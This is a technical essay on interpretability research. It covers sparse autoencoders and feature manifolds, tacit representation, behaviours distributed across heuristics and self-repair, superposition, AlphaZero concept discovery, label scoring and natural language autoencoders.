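An SAE has to rebuild each point from features whose strengths cannot be negative. Four features, pointing at midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m., are enough to do this perfectly. For 3 a.m., the midnight and 6 a.m. features each need a strength of 0.71, a total of 1.41. But many SAEs are trained with a penalty on total strength, and eight features would give 3 a.m. a feature of its own, with a strength of 1. With $N$ evenly spaced features, the worst-placed time needs a total of $1/\cos(\pi/N)$, so the penalty keeps falling as features are added, though by less each time. If only one feature may be active at once, extra features also reduce the error:

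| Features on the circle | Highest total strength, two active | Variance explained, one active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 | 82% |
| 8 | 1.08 | 95% |
| 24 | 1.01 | 99.4% |

When a dictionary divides the circle that represents time of day into 24 features, each hour has an accurate label, such as "around 3 p.m.", but no single feature represents the time of day. Moving six hours later is a quarter turn of the circle, but describing it with the dictionary's features takes 24 separate rules, one for each hour.

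In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on a circle and got this kind of tiling. They worry that common shapes could use up features that would otherwise go to rare concepts. In one simulation with a single such shape, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million distinct concepts. However, when the distance from the centre varied as well as the angle, their SAEs did not tile the shape and soon stopped improving. Michaud and colleagues don't know which case is closer to real models.

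Simple curves are a poor explanation for the nonlinear error in Gemma's middle layers, because that error stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew. Tiling a curve with few features does leave an error that a linear map mostly can't predict, but in the one-feature case above, this error drops from 18% of the variance to under 1% as the number of features rises from 4 to 24. Curves could still explain the error if larger dictionaries used their extra features for something other than tiling the curves.

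### Grouping features and mapping regions

The tiling is messier in real models than in the toy case. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, and all of them spread each shape over many partly redundant features. On the curve for years, some features were active on years with the same final digit, while others tracked the decade. Many different tilings can cover one curve equally well, which may partly explain why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features.

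One remedy is to sort the features of an existing dictionary back into groups. Similarity of direction is an unreliable way to do this, because features for midnight and noon belong to the same circle but point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that it failed to separate the features for colours, days and temperatures. Statistics on which features tend to be active together, or tend not to be, worked much better.

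Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, make a related point about interference, which researchers usually measure by the angle between two features. They define it instead as

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often both features are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths when they are. Midnight and noon have a cosine similarity of −1, but if they are never active together, their interference is zero. Two features with a similarity of only 0.1 can interfere more if they are often active together. This quantity describes how features combine in the reconstruction, and Costa and Tolooshams caution that it does not by itself show any effect on the model's behaviour.

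A more radical remedy is to give up the single dictionary of directions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into as many as 32,000 regions and describe an activation as

$$x \approx \mu_k + W_k z_k$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$, the ten columns of $W_k$ are directions that apply only in that region, and $z_k$ gives the activation's position along them. One region in Llama 3.1 8B covers genres of fiction and film, and its local directions separate fantasy, television series and spy stories.

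Weighted by size, 96% of this decomposition was interpretable, compared with 29% for SAEs. The comparison somewhat favours the regions, because each activation has only two parts to interpret, and annotators judged the local part by whether nearby examples shared a concept, while each SAE feature needed a written description that fitted the context. The intervention results are more convincing. On Gemma 2 2B, the method scored 85.7 at isolating information about which continent something belongs to, against 71.7 for an SAE, and its median steering score was about twice as high, though prompting steered the model better than either. *Through the LENS*, another 2026 paper, extends the method to models that process images as well as text.

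A concept can also be split across regions, and someone still has to work out which ones belong together. "Emotions", for instance, covers several neighbouring regions, including ones for happiness and surprise. Of 670 regions that Shafran and colleagues checked, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

### Did researchers find only what they already knew?

People had names for days, months, temperatures and character counts before anyone looked for them in a model. Perhaps researchers find curves only for quantities they think to vary, in which case we can infer little from these successes about the shapes they haven't found. Gurnee and colleagues partly concede this, as they consider geometric analysis straightforward for known continuous variables but hard for concepts that nobody knows how to parametrise. Engels and colleagues were unsure why they had found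 so few interpretable shapes. Their grouping method may have been too weak, they may have failed to recognise some shapes, or there may not be many.

The history of the line-break study counts against the strongest version of this objection. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they first tried probes and interventions without a dictionary. Until they looked at the dictionary features, they hadn't thought to distinguish the character count from the line width, or expected the model to store the width only at newlines. Bhalla and colleagues went further and grouped features without choosing a quantity in advance. They found known shapes and a new one for how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. But this is only one example, and they call recovering shapes this way unreliable.

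Even in the line-break study, the feature dictionary did not show which quantity the features represented, so the researchers had to guess it. They saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines, and could tell them apart only after testing them on text with controlled line widths.

A list of one-dimensional concepts doesn't capture computations like these, but people can still name them. Once someone has found the curve, "characters since the last newline" describes every point on it. If the curve represents a quantity that nobody has thought of, an auditor might see only a few loosely related features, each with a plausible label, and have no obvious reason to look for a curve.

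## Which behaviours are spread over many parts?

A curve for character counts takes up several dimensions, but a researcher can point to it and name the quantity it tracks. Some behaviours may have no part of the model that a researcher can point to in this way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an example in his 1977 review of Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*. The designer of a chess program complained about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually expect to chase that queen around the board. Yet no part of the rival program was equivalent to the sentence "I should get my queen out early".

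### How a program can have a habit that no part of it records

Cummins (1986) asked in *Inexplicit Information* what could make such a remark true. The mundane possibility is that the program's text never mentions this goal, but the running program creates it. For example, a rule to deploy the highest-rated piece would produce the goal of deploying the queen when applied in the opening. The equivalent in a language model would be a goal that nobody can find by reading the weights but that appears in the activations, where interpretability researchers usually look.

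Some chess programs bring the queen out early because of the order of their steps, without ever creating a goal to do so. Suppose a program checks its pieces from the least to the most valuable, and moves on to the next piece only if it finds no acceptable move. Although the queen comes late in this order, the program will soon reach it if the programmer designed the scoring for later stages of the game. Aggressive moves are easier to make in those stages, so few opening moves by the lesser pieces will score well enough.

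Cummins also imagines a chess program with weak tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit this weakness until only the queen can protect the knights. The program's habit of protecting its knights with its queen therefore depends on its opponents as well as the program itself, much as the directions "two lefts, a right" lead to a particular house only from a particular starting point. Someone who studied only the program, and not how people play against it, would probably miss the habit.

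Dennett calls knowledge of this general kind tacit representation. It shows in what a system does, but no part of the system records it. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, explains the idea with Dennett's example of a pocket calculator. A calculator that looked up "2 + 2 = 4" in a stored table would represent that fact explicitly. Real calculators have no such table. Engineers arranged their circuits to produce the right answers without looking up any rule of arithmetic. Spitzer argues that the circuits still represent how to add, because they carry that information and have the function of carrying it. Even so, the calculator has no part that an investigator could label "2 + 2 = 4".

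A regress argument, which goes back to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, suggests that some abilities have to be tacit. Suppose a system could apply a rule only by consulting a stored statement of it. It would then need a second statement of how to apply the first, a third for the second, and so on without end. So the system must be able to apply some rules without consulting a statement of them. Similarly, a chess player who pictures the board still has to choose a move on it, which is nearly the same problem as choosing one on the real board.

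This argument shows that not everything can be explicit, but it doesn't show how much is tacit. The standard reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, separates a program's rules from its data. Some rules must be built into the machine, but the data, such as the positions of chess pieces, must be explicit, or the rules would have nothing to work on. In a transformer, the weights roughly correspond to the rules and the activations to the data. If the comparison holds, methods that read only activations should be able to find what a model is working on, but could miss a disposition built into its weights.

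### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, later the first author of the Google DeepMind study on detecting harmful intent, applied Dennett's argument to interpretability in a 2024 essay. Smith distinguished two claims that researchers often treat as one. The weak linear representation hypothesis is that models represent some features as directions. The strong hypothesis is that they represent all features this way, so that a model's whole computation consists of operations on directions. Plenty of evidence supports the weak hypothesis, but finding many directions does little to support the strong one, because a method designed to find directions can't find anything else.

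People who use SAEs often also assume that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand. Combined with the strong hypothesis, this assumption gives what Smith called the strong feature hypothesis. It implies that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model, so an auditor could check whether the model is safe by going through the catalogue.

Smith gave several reasons to doubt this. A model might represent coloured shapes using three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with room for more features could learn all nine combinations instead of these six parts, and would then describe each input precisely without showing how the model combines colour and shape. A model might also count how many times it has repeated some internal step. This count would have a simple role but match no property of the text, so a person would struggle to label it by looking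 at the texts on which it was active.

The chess program AlphaZero is a harder case. It may choose one move over another because a search through many possible continuations gave the first a better expected result. The program must record its choice, but it may not record the reasons anywhere.

Some SAE features seem to have internal roles that their labels wouldn't describe. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights, rather than the texts on which features are active, to work out which words each feature is tied to and how it affects attention in the next layer. In Gemma 2, about a quarter of features promoted a coherent group of words, such as variants of "trust". This share depends on the researchers' thresholds, so it isn't a good estimate of how many features have meanings.

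The interventions in the same study are more informative. Liu and Deng chose features that should control what a token attends to, removed them, and compared the result with removing a similar feature active at the same position. The median change in attention was at least 43 times as large for the chosen features. People may be able to name such roles, but only by examining what a feature does as well as when it is active.

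In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that it should have been more confident, and thought a better title would have said that the strong feature hypothesis is wrong, not that it could be. Smith now thought the regress ruled out any version of the hypothesis in which every feature has a single meaning. If a model recognises Arabic by activating an "Arabic" feature, someone still has to explain what makes that feature activate on Arabic.

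The regress shows that a catalogue of labels can't be a full explanation, but directions could still be the right parts, because the regress may end harmlessly. For example, the "Arabic" feature could get its input from features for individual letters, which get theirs straight from the tokens, so no other part would need to detect Arabic. An explanation of this kind needs the connections between features as well as their names, and attribution graphs are meant to provide both.

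### What a looser notion of feature costs

Researchers can protect the feature hypothesis by loosening the definition of a feature. The circle for days of the week is a counterexample if every feature must be a single direction, but not if a feature may also be a circle. They could also count curves, regions and groups of neurons that work together as features, but the hypothesis rules out less with each addition. If anything with a function counts as a feature, the claim that models compute with features is trivially true, and we have no reason to expect that anyone could list every feature.

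Another defence is that a dictionary can be useful without containing the model's own parts. If a dictionary has "red square" and "red circle" where the model has "red", "square" and "circle", a reader still learns what the model represents, and may be able to recover the original parts from the connections. This seems reasonable for someone who wants a translation. However, a list of the raw neurons contains all of this information too, but nobody can read it. So the defence works only if the dictionary is readable and also leaves little out, and SAEs have trouble capturing enough of the information.

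Holism about meaning, the view that expressions get their meanings from their relations to other expressions, raises a related doubt about labelling parts one at a time. Language models appear to fit this view, since they place words with similar meanings near each other. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) asks whether SAE features undermine it, because the meaning of "king" might instead be a combination of features such as "royal" and "masculine". Grindrod concludes that holism still holds, provided the features are countable.

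An extreme holist would say that a symbol's identity depends on every detail of its role. According to a later version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two thinkers would then never share a mental language, since their thinking always differs somewhat. Interpretability doesn't need such a strict view, but a milder holism has practical consequences. Smith found features in small models that, in one circuit, tracked whether a noun was singular or plural. In the texts that activated them most, the same features seemed to have a narrower role. A label based only on those texts would have described the circuit badly.

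### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

These arguments show that a behaviour could be spread over many parts. Arithmetic is one of the few behaviours whose parts researchers have examined in detail. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues argued that several language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules of thumb, rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

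Nikankin and colleagues first found the neurons that matter most for arithmetic prompts, then examined when each one is active and which answers it promotes. For 47 + 35, for example, one neuron might respond when the answer is between 75 and 89, another when it ends in 2, and another when the first number is in the forties. Each neuron promotes many answers, most of them wrong, but more of the neurons promote 82 than any other number. They sorted the neurons by type of heuristic and disabled those relevant to a given prompt. This reduced accuracy more than disabling the same number of other important neurons, so the heuristics appear to contribute to the model's answers.

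In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a more unified account of addition, finding that three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, represent a number as a point on a generalised helix. This shape combines a straight line for the number's size with circles whose periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add two numbers, the model combines their angles. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. These add up to 432 degrees, the same position as 72 degrees, which represents 2, the last digit of 12.

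The two accounts may describe the same neurons. Suppose a neuron's input depends on the answer $n$ through

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(n-82)}{100}\right)$$

and the neuron is active only when this value is above 0.9. For answers below 100, it will be active from 75 to 89, and someone who looks at its activity will describe it as a heuristic for that range. A neuron with a period of 10 will similarly look like a heuristic for the last digit. What appears to be a bag of unrelated rules at the level of neurons may have a much shorter description in terms of waves. The addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama fit this interpretation, because they also use circles.

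But the shorter description is incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that certain components turn the helices for the two numbers into the helix for their sum, but they did not know exactly how. The neurons that do this may still use a collection of approximations that no simple formula describes. Arithmetic is also an unusually favourable case, because mathematicians already had a good description of periodic functions. Researchers have no comparable theory of what makes a request suspicious or an excuse convincing, so if a model judges these with a bag of heuristics, they may not find a shorter description.

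### When removing a part changes nothing

A behaviour can be reliable even if none of its causes seems important. Imagine a model that starts with even odds of refusing a request, and has 200 heuristics that each add 0.02 to the log-odds of refusal. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing, so even odds are 0. The contributions add up to 4, and the probability of refusal is

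$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4}} \approx 0.98$$

Removing a single heuristic has almost no effect on this probability, and even removing half of them leaves refusal likely:

| Heuristics removed | Log-odds | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 98.2% |
| 1 | 3.98 | 98.2% |
| 20 | 3.60 | 97.3% |
| 100 | 2.00 | 88.1% |
| 200 | 0.00 | 50.0% |

An investigator who ablates the heuristics one at a time and keeps only those that change the probability by at least one percentage point will keep none. Explaining 80% of the log-odds takes 160 parts. Each part might have a good name, but the list would be hard to use, and pruning it would remove the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

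The decision could still be easy to find. If all 200 heuristics write to the same "refuse" direction, a probe placed after them will detect it, and removing that direction will undo their combined effect. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found such a refusal direction in many chat models. So a behaviour can be spread over many parts at one layer and concentrated in a single direction at a later one. That direction may be enough to detect or block refusal, but predicting which new requests the model will refuse requires knowing about the heuristics.

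Ablation can also change little because another part takes over, an effect researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues found an early example in 2022, in the small model GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", and three attention heads do most of the copying. Disabling all three shrank the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" by only about 5%, because backup heads that had contributed little copied the name instead.

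In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole layers in a model with 7 billion parameters. They called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its heads. The model compensated even though it was not trained with random parts disabled, a method that would encourage a network to develop backups. Some of the compensation came from late MLP layers that normally suppress the leading answer but did so less after the ablation.

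In 2024, Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. They traced part of it to normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream before later components use it. Removing one head's output can make the stream smaller, so the rescaling makes everything else in it count for more. Some apparent self-repair therefore happens without a backup mechanism.

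An investigator can tell self-repair from a behaviour with many small causes by removing parts in groups. With the 200 heuristics, removing two lowers the log-odds by 0.04, twice the effect of removing one. If two heads can each produce the behaviour alone, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both destroys the behaviour. The investigator can also measure a part's direct effect on the output while holding later parts fixed. This effect is large for a head with a backup and small for one heuristic among hundreds.

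Steering experiments are weaker evidence that some behaviours are spread over many parts. In 2024, Tan and colleagues tested steering directions for dozens of behaviours and found that many did not steer well. The effect varied greatly between prompts, and for some behaviours it was the opposite of what was intended on a large share of prompts. We would expect this if a behaviour depends on different heuristics for different prompts, because one average direction can't match them all. But a poorly chosen direction could cause the same problem. Researchers derive these directions from pairs of contrasting examples, and Tan and colleagues found that accidental patterns in the examples, such as which letter marks an answer, explained some of the variation.

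### Computation in superposition

Models may also spread a computation over many neurons because this lets them do more with a limited number. Computation in superposition means working on overlapping features without first separating them. Whether a model can do this depends on how much the features interfere with each other.

Suppose the features have random directions of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, and $k$ of them are active at strength 1. To read feature $i$ from the activation $x$, a later layer can take the dot product of $x$ with that feature's direction $v_i$:

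$$v_i \cdot x = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of the feature being read, and the sum is interference from the others. Two random directions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is as likely to be negative as positive. The terms therefore partly cancel, and the typical size of the sum is about

$$\sqrt{k}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}=\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

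With 25 active features in 10,000 dimensions, the noise is about 0.05, while a feature that is present gives a reading of about 1. With 2,500 active features, the noise would be 0.5 and would often be large enough to make an absent feature look present.

The number of features active at once matters more than the total number, but each inactive feature is another chance for a false reading. With a million features and noise of 0.05, a threshold of 0.2 would let through about 30 false readings, more than the 25 real ones. Raising the threshold to 0.25 would cut the false readings to fewer than one on average. Neurons can apply such a threshold, so a network can remove much of the noise before it builds up over many layers.

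Hänni and colleagues worked out in 2024 how a network could compute in this way. Their network has to detect every pair of features that are active together. With $m$ features there are about $m^2/2$ pairs, but they showed that the number of neurons needed grows only as fast as $m^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. In a simple version of the idea, each neuron reads a random selection of features and is active only if at least two of them are present. To check for a particular pair, a later layer averages the neurons that read both features. Each neuron therefore helps to detect many pairs.

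This proves that such networks are possible, but doesn't show that trained language models use the same method. In the construction, each pair still has its own direction across the neurons, so computation in superposition is compatible with the strong linear hypothesis. It mainly rules out explanations that assign each neuron a single function.

Weak contributions are harder to recover. If interference adds independent noise of 0.05 to each of the 200 heuristics' contributions of 0.02, any single contribution is smaller than its noise. But the contributions add up to 4, while the noise adds up to only about 0.7, because independent errors partly cancel. The model can therefore refuse reliably even though an investigator who examines one heuristic on one prompt can't tell its effect from interference. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the noise to 0.005 and reveal the contribution,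 but only if the same heuristic is active on all of them. An SAE that keeps only the strongest features on each token would tend to leave such contributions in the unexplained remainder.

### Behaviour spread over a long run

A behaviour can be spread over time as well as over neurons. Agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser, may take thousands of steps. Suppose a coding agent makes 10,000 small choices between a careful option and a careless one, and picks the careless one 52% of the time instead of 50%. It will make about 200 extra careless choices, four times the typical random variation. Yet an explanation of any single choice might contain only ordinary reasons, such as saving time.

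Some of the causes may also be outside the activations. An agent writes notes and code, reads them again later, and responds to whatever its tools return. If it writes a plan in a file, an auditor can read the plan. If its behaviour depends on how a website or another agent responds, the case is closer to that of Cummins's chess program, whose opponents drew out its queen.

Ordinary SAEs cope badly with long texts because they process each token separately. If 128 features are active on each token, 10,000 tokens produce 1.28 million feature activations, many of which reflect particular words or grammar. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained an SAE on one average activation for each turn, meaning a single message from the user or the assistant:

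$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} x_t$$

Here $T$ is the set of tokens in the turn, and $|T|$ is their number. Averaging mostly removes details that change from token to token and keeps a topic or tone that lasts through the whole turn. The SAE describes the turn with about 128 features, however long it is.

Der and colleagues tested this on the open model Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. In one example, the assistant wrongly wrote that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. An ordinary SAE's active features were about digits and numerical reasoning. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for incorrect answers to this type of puzzle, which is a property of the whole answer rather than of any single token.

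They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge on 2,000 turns. Given a list of features, it picked the matching turn out of ten 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% of the time with an ordinary SAE's most strongly active features. But when it compared the two lists with a summary of the turn, it chose the turn-averaged list as the more complete description 79.7% of the time. An ordinary SAE is better at picking up distinctive details, while a turn-averaged one better describes the general character of a message.

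The preference depends somewhat on the judge. When the researchers wrote the start of the judge's answer, a common way to control its format, Sonnet chose between these two lists almost at random. The smaller model Haiku preferred the turn-averaged list with or without this opening. Turn-averaging also scored better on a separate measure of text similarity, which needed no judge but still used feature descriptions written by a language model.

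Turn-averaging also makes attribution graphs much smaller. For a 10-turn conversation of 250 tokens, Der and colleagues estimate about 5,000 nodes across four layers instead of 128,000. They used the method on a 14-turn conversation in which the assistant first refused, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The graph linked the nonsense to a feature for jailbreak prompts, and that feature to earlier ones for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers. With an ordinary SAE, they found no feature for adversarial prompts, and tracing the nonsense back led to unrelated features, such as one for chemical names. This is a single conversation, and they put together the final graph by hand.

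The smaller graphs leave out more of the computation. On 300 other conversations, turn-averaged features explained less of what the model did than ordinary features, and their link strengths predicted the effects of interventions less well. Der and colleagues also trained a nested SAE, in which some features have to rebuild the turn's average and the full set has to rebuild each token. It explained the most computation of the three, but the judge ranked its descriptions of whole turns below those of the other two.

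Averaging works well for a tone or persona that lasts for a whole message, but a feature active at strength 1 on one token of a 500-token turn adds only 0.002 to the average. Der and colleagues tested their method on chats and on documents of up to about 30,000 tokens, and it still identified the documents' main topics. They did not test it on agents, whose runs may contain one decisive action among thousands of routine ones.

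## Do models use concepts that people have no word for?

People may have no word for what a part of a model does, even when a behaviour depends on that part alone. The part may represent a concept that people lack but could learn. It may track something that makes sense only inside the program, such as how many times a loop has run. Or no description may fit it better than a list of all the cases in which it is active.

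A loop counter, an example from Smith's essay, is the easiest of these to put into words. The phrase "number of passes completed" describes it fully, but a researcher would think of that phrase only after finding out what the rest of the model does with the count.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the model's activations for concepts that chess players lack.

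AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves. Schut and colleagues compared the sequence that the search preferred with worse ones it had considered, and assumed that some concept explained the preference. They then looked for a direction $v$ such that

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every move } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activation after $t$ moves of the preferred sequence, and $z_t^{-}$ is the same for a worse one. The concept therefore has to be at least as strong throughout the preferred sequence. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Among the directions that met these conditions, they favoured those that involve few neurons.

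Many of the resulting directions stood for things players already know, or applied to only one position. To find concepts that AlphaZero learned late, the researchers used only positions where two strong versions of the program disagreed about the best move. They also kept only concepts that could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained this version on some of those positions, tested it on the rest, and compared the results with those from training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

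The last filter was for novelty. The researchers collected activations from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and tried to reconstruct each concept's direction from the main patterns in each set. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games consistently reconstructed it better, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original directions passed both filters.

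Four grandmasters, who had all won world championship titles, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
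| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves than usual, and the study had no comparison group trained on unrelated AlphaZero positions to test this. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because only AlphaZero's own move counted as correct. According to an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the players often mentioned that move in their comments after training but then chose a different one.

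In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, to provoke a pawn move that weakens the shelter around Black's king, and then retreated to e3. In one continuation, this weakness lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this combination was new to the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people partly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position.

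These concepts still have no good names. The researchers describe one of them as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any label oversimplifies. The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, so people can apparently learn a concept before anyone has a word for it. But the teachability filter removed any concept that another network could not learn from examples, so we can learn little from the experiment about whether AlphaZero has concepts that nobody could learn.

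### Coining new words

Researchers can invent a name for a concept that has none. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers should do this often, because people and machines divide up the world differently and a familiar word can hide the difference. In 2017, for example, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept something like "sentiment-M" (M for machine), as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

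Hewitt and colleagues largely accept that enough existing words can describe anything, but they think long descriptions are hard to use. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one, and we could not form words like "houseboat".

Researchers can teach a model a new word by adding it to the vocabulary and training only its embedding. In earlier work, one such word stood for the model's own idea of a good answer. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), a follow-up, trained a word that made Gemma 3 4B answer in a single sentence. When asked for synonyms for it, the model included "lack" in its list. The paper calls this a machine-only synonym, a word that has an effect on the model but seems wrong to people. A new word lets people refer to a concept and trigger it, but they still have to work out what it means,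 and the model's own definition may not help much.

### How researchers score automatic labels

Dictionaries with millions of features need automatic labels, which a language model usually writes from the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Researchers then test how well the label predicts what the feature does. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) lists the standard tests:

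- Detection: a judge model reads the label and decides which texts activate the feature.
- Fuzzing: the judge sees texts with some words marked, and decides whether those are the words on which the feature is active.
- Simulation: the judge predicts how active the feature is on each token.
- Intervention: researchers change the feature's strength and check whether the label fits the effect on the model's output.

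A label can score high on the detection test but low on the fuzzing test. *DECODE* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the label captures the general context but misses the pattern in the individual tokens.

A label can also be accurate without distinguishing its feature from others. In one set of annotations, 101 features shared the label "plural nouns". *Descriptive Collision* therefore proposes a discrimination test that compares each feature with its neighbours, the features active on the most similar texts. A judge must use the label to tell which text activates the feature and which activates a neighbour.

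The tests can be faulty. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. A rule that counts the marked words without reading the label reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, where guessing gives 0.5, although Chen had to tell it how many words were marked in the wrong examples. The language-model judges reached 0.838. They probably weren't relying on this shortcut, because removing it did not change the score of the one judge Chen retested. Still, a high score on such a test is weak evidence that the label is good. Chen did not find that published rankings of dictionaries are wrong.

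In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to label features without looking at any texts. They inserted a feature's direction into a language model's activations and trained the later layers to write the label. With the largest Gemma 3 model, 52% of the new labels for layer 16 features agreed with Neuronpedia's, but only about 27% did at layer 53. At a late layer of the smallest model, about 5% agreed.

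Features in late layers may still have names despite these figures. When researchers insert a direction late, few layers remain to turn it into words. The reference labels also came from the usual text-based method, so agreement with them doesn't prove that a label is right. Meng and colleagues tested only features whose existing labels had passed a quality check, which left out the features hardest to name.

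### Turning an activation into text and back

Label scores apply to one feature at a time, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation in words, and its score measures how much of the activation can be recovered from them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the method, which was developed at Anthropic. Anthropic now uses it to audit models before release.

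An NLA consists of two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a prompt asking it to describe an activation, with the activation in place of one of the prompt's tokens, and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

At first, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce these guesses from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses.

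Reinforcement learning follows. The verbaliser writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$, the reconstructor turns it into an estimate $\hat{h}(z)$, and the verbaliser receives the reward

$$r = -\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2$$

so descriptions that lead to accurate estimates become more likely. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to make better estimates from whatever the verbaliser writes. A penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its original style, but nothing in the reward depends on whether a description is true.

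After the first stage, the descriptions preserved about 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. The researchers scale all activations to the same length beforehand, so the score doesn't measure how large an activation was.

The descriptions also became more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on five tasks with known answers, and scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6 on one task. A language model with access to the original input would probably do well on all five tasks, so these results don't show that an NLA reveals anything beyond the input.

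*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives better evidence of that. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the texts themselves. The activations therefore contained information that the model could not state when asked, and the NLA put some of it into words.

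The descriptions also have some connection to what the model does next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation midway through a couplet, where the model was about to rhyme with "rabbit", and changed the rabbit to a mouse. They rebuilt activations from both versions and steered the model with the difference. This made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time.

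### True, false and private descriptions

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of their claims. One source text gave the real name of the performer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA correctly conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis" and then as "Tracy Ellzell".

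Yet a judge who read only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Some claims that the source doesn't support may also reflect the model's guesses about what comes next, which would make them accurate descriptions of the activation. That explanation doesn't easily account for two incompatible names.

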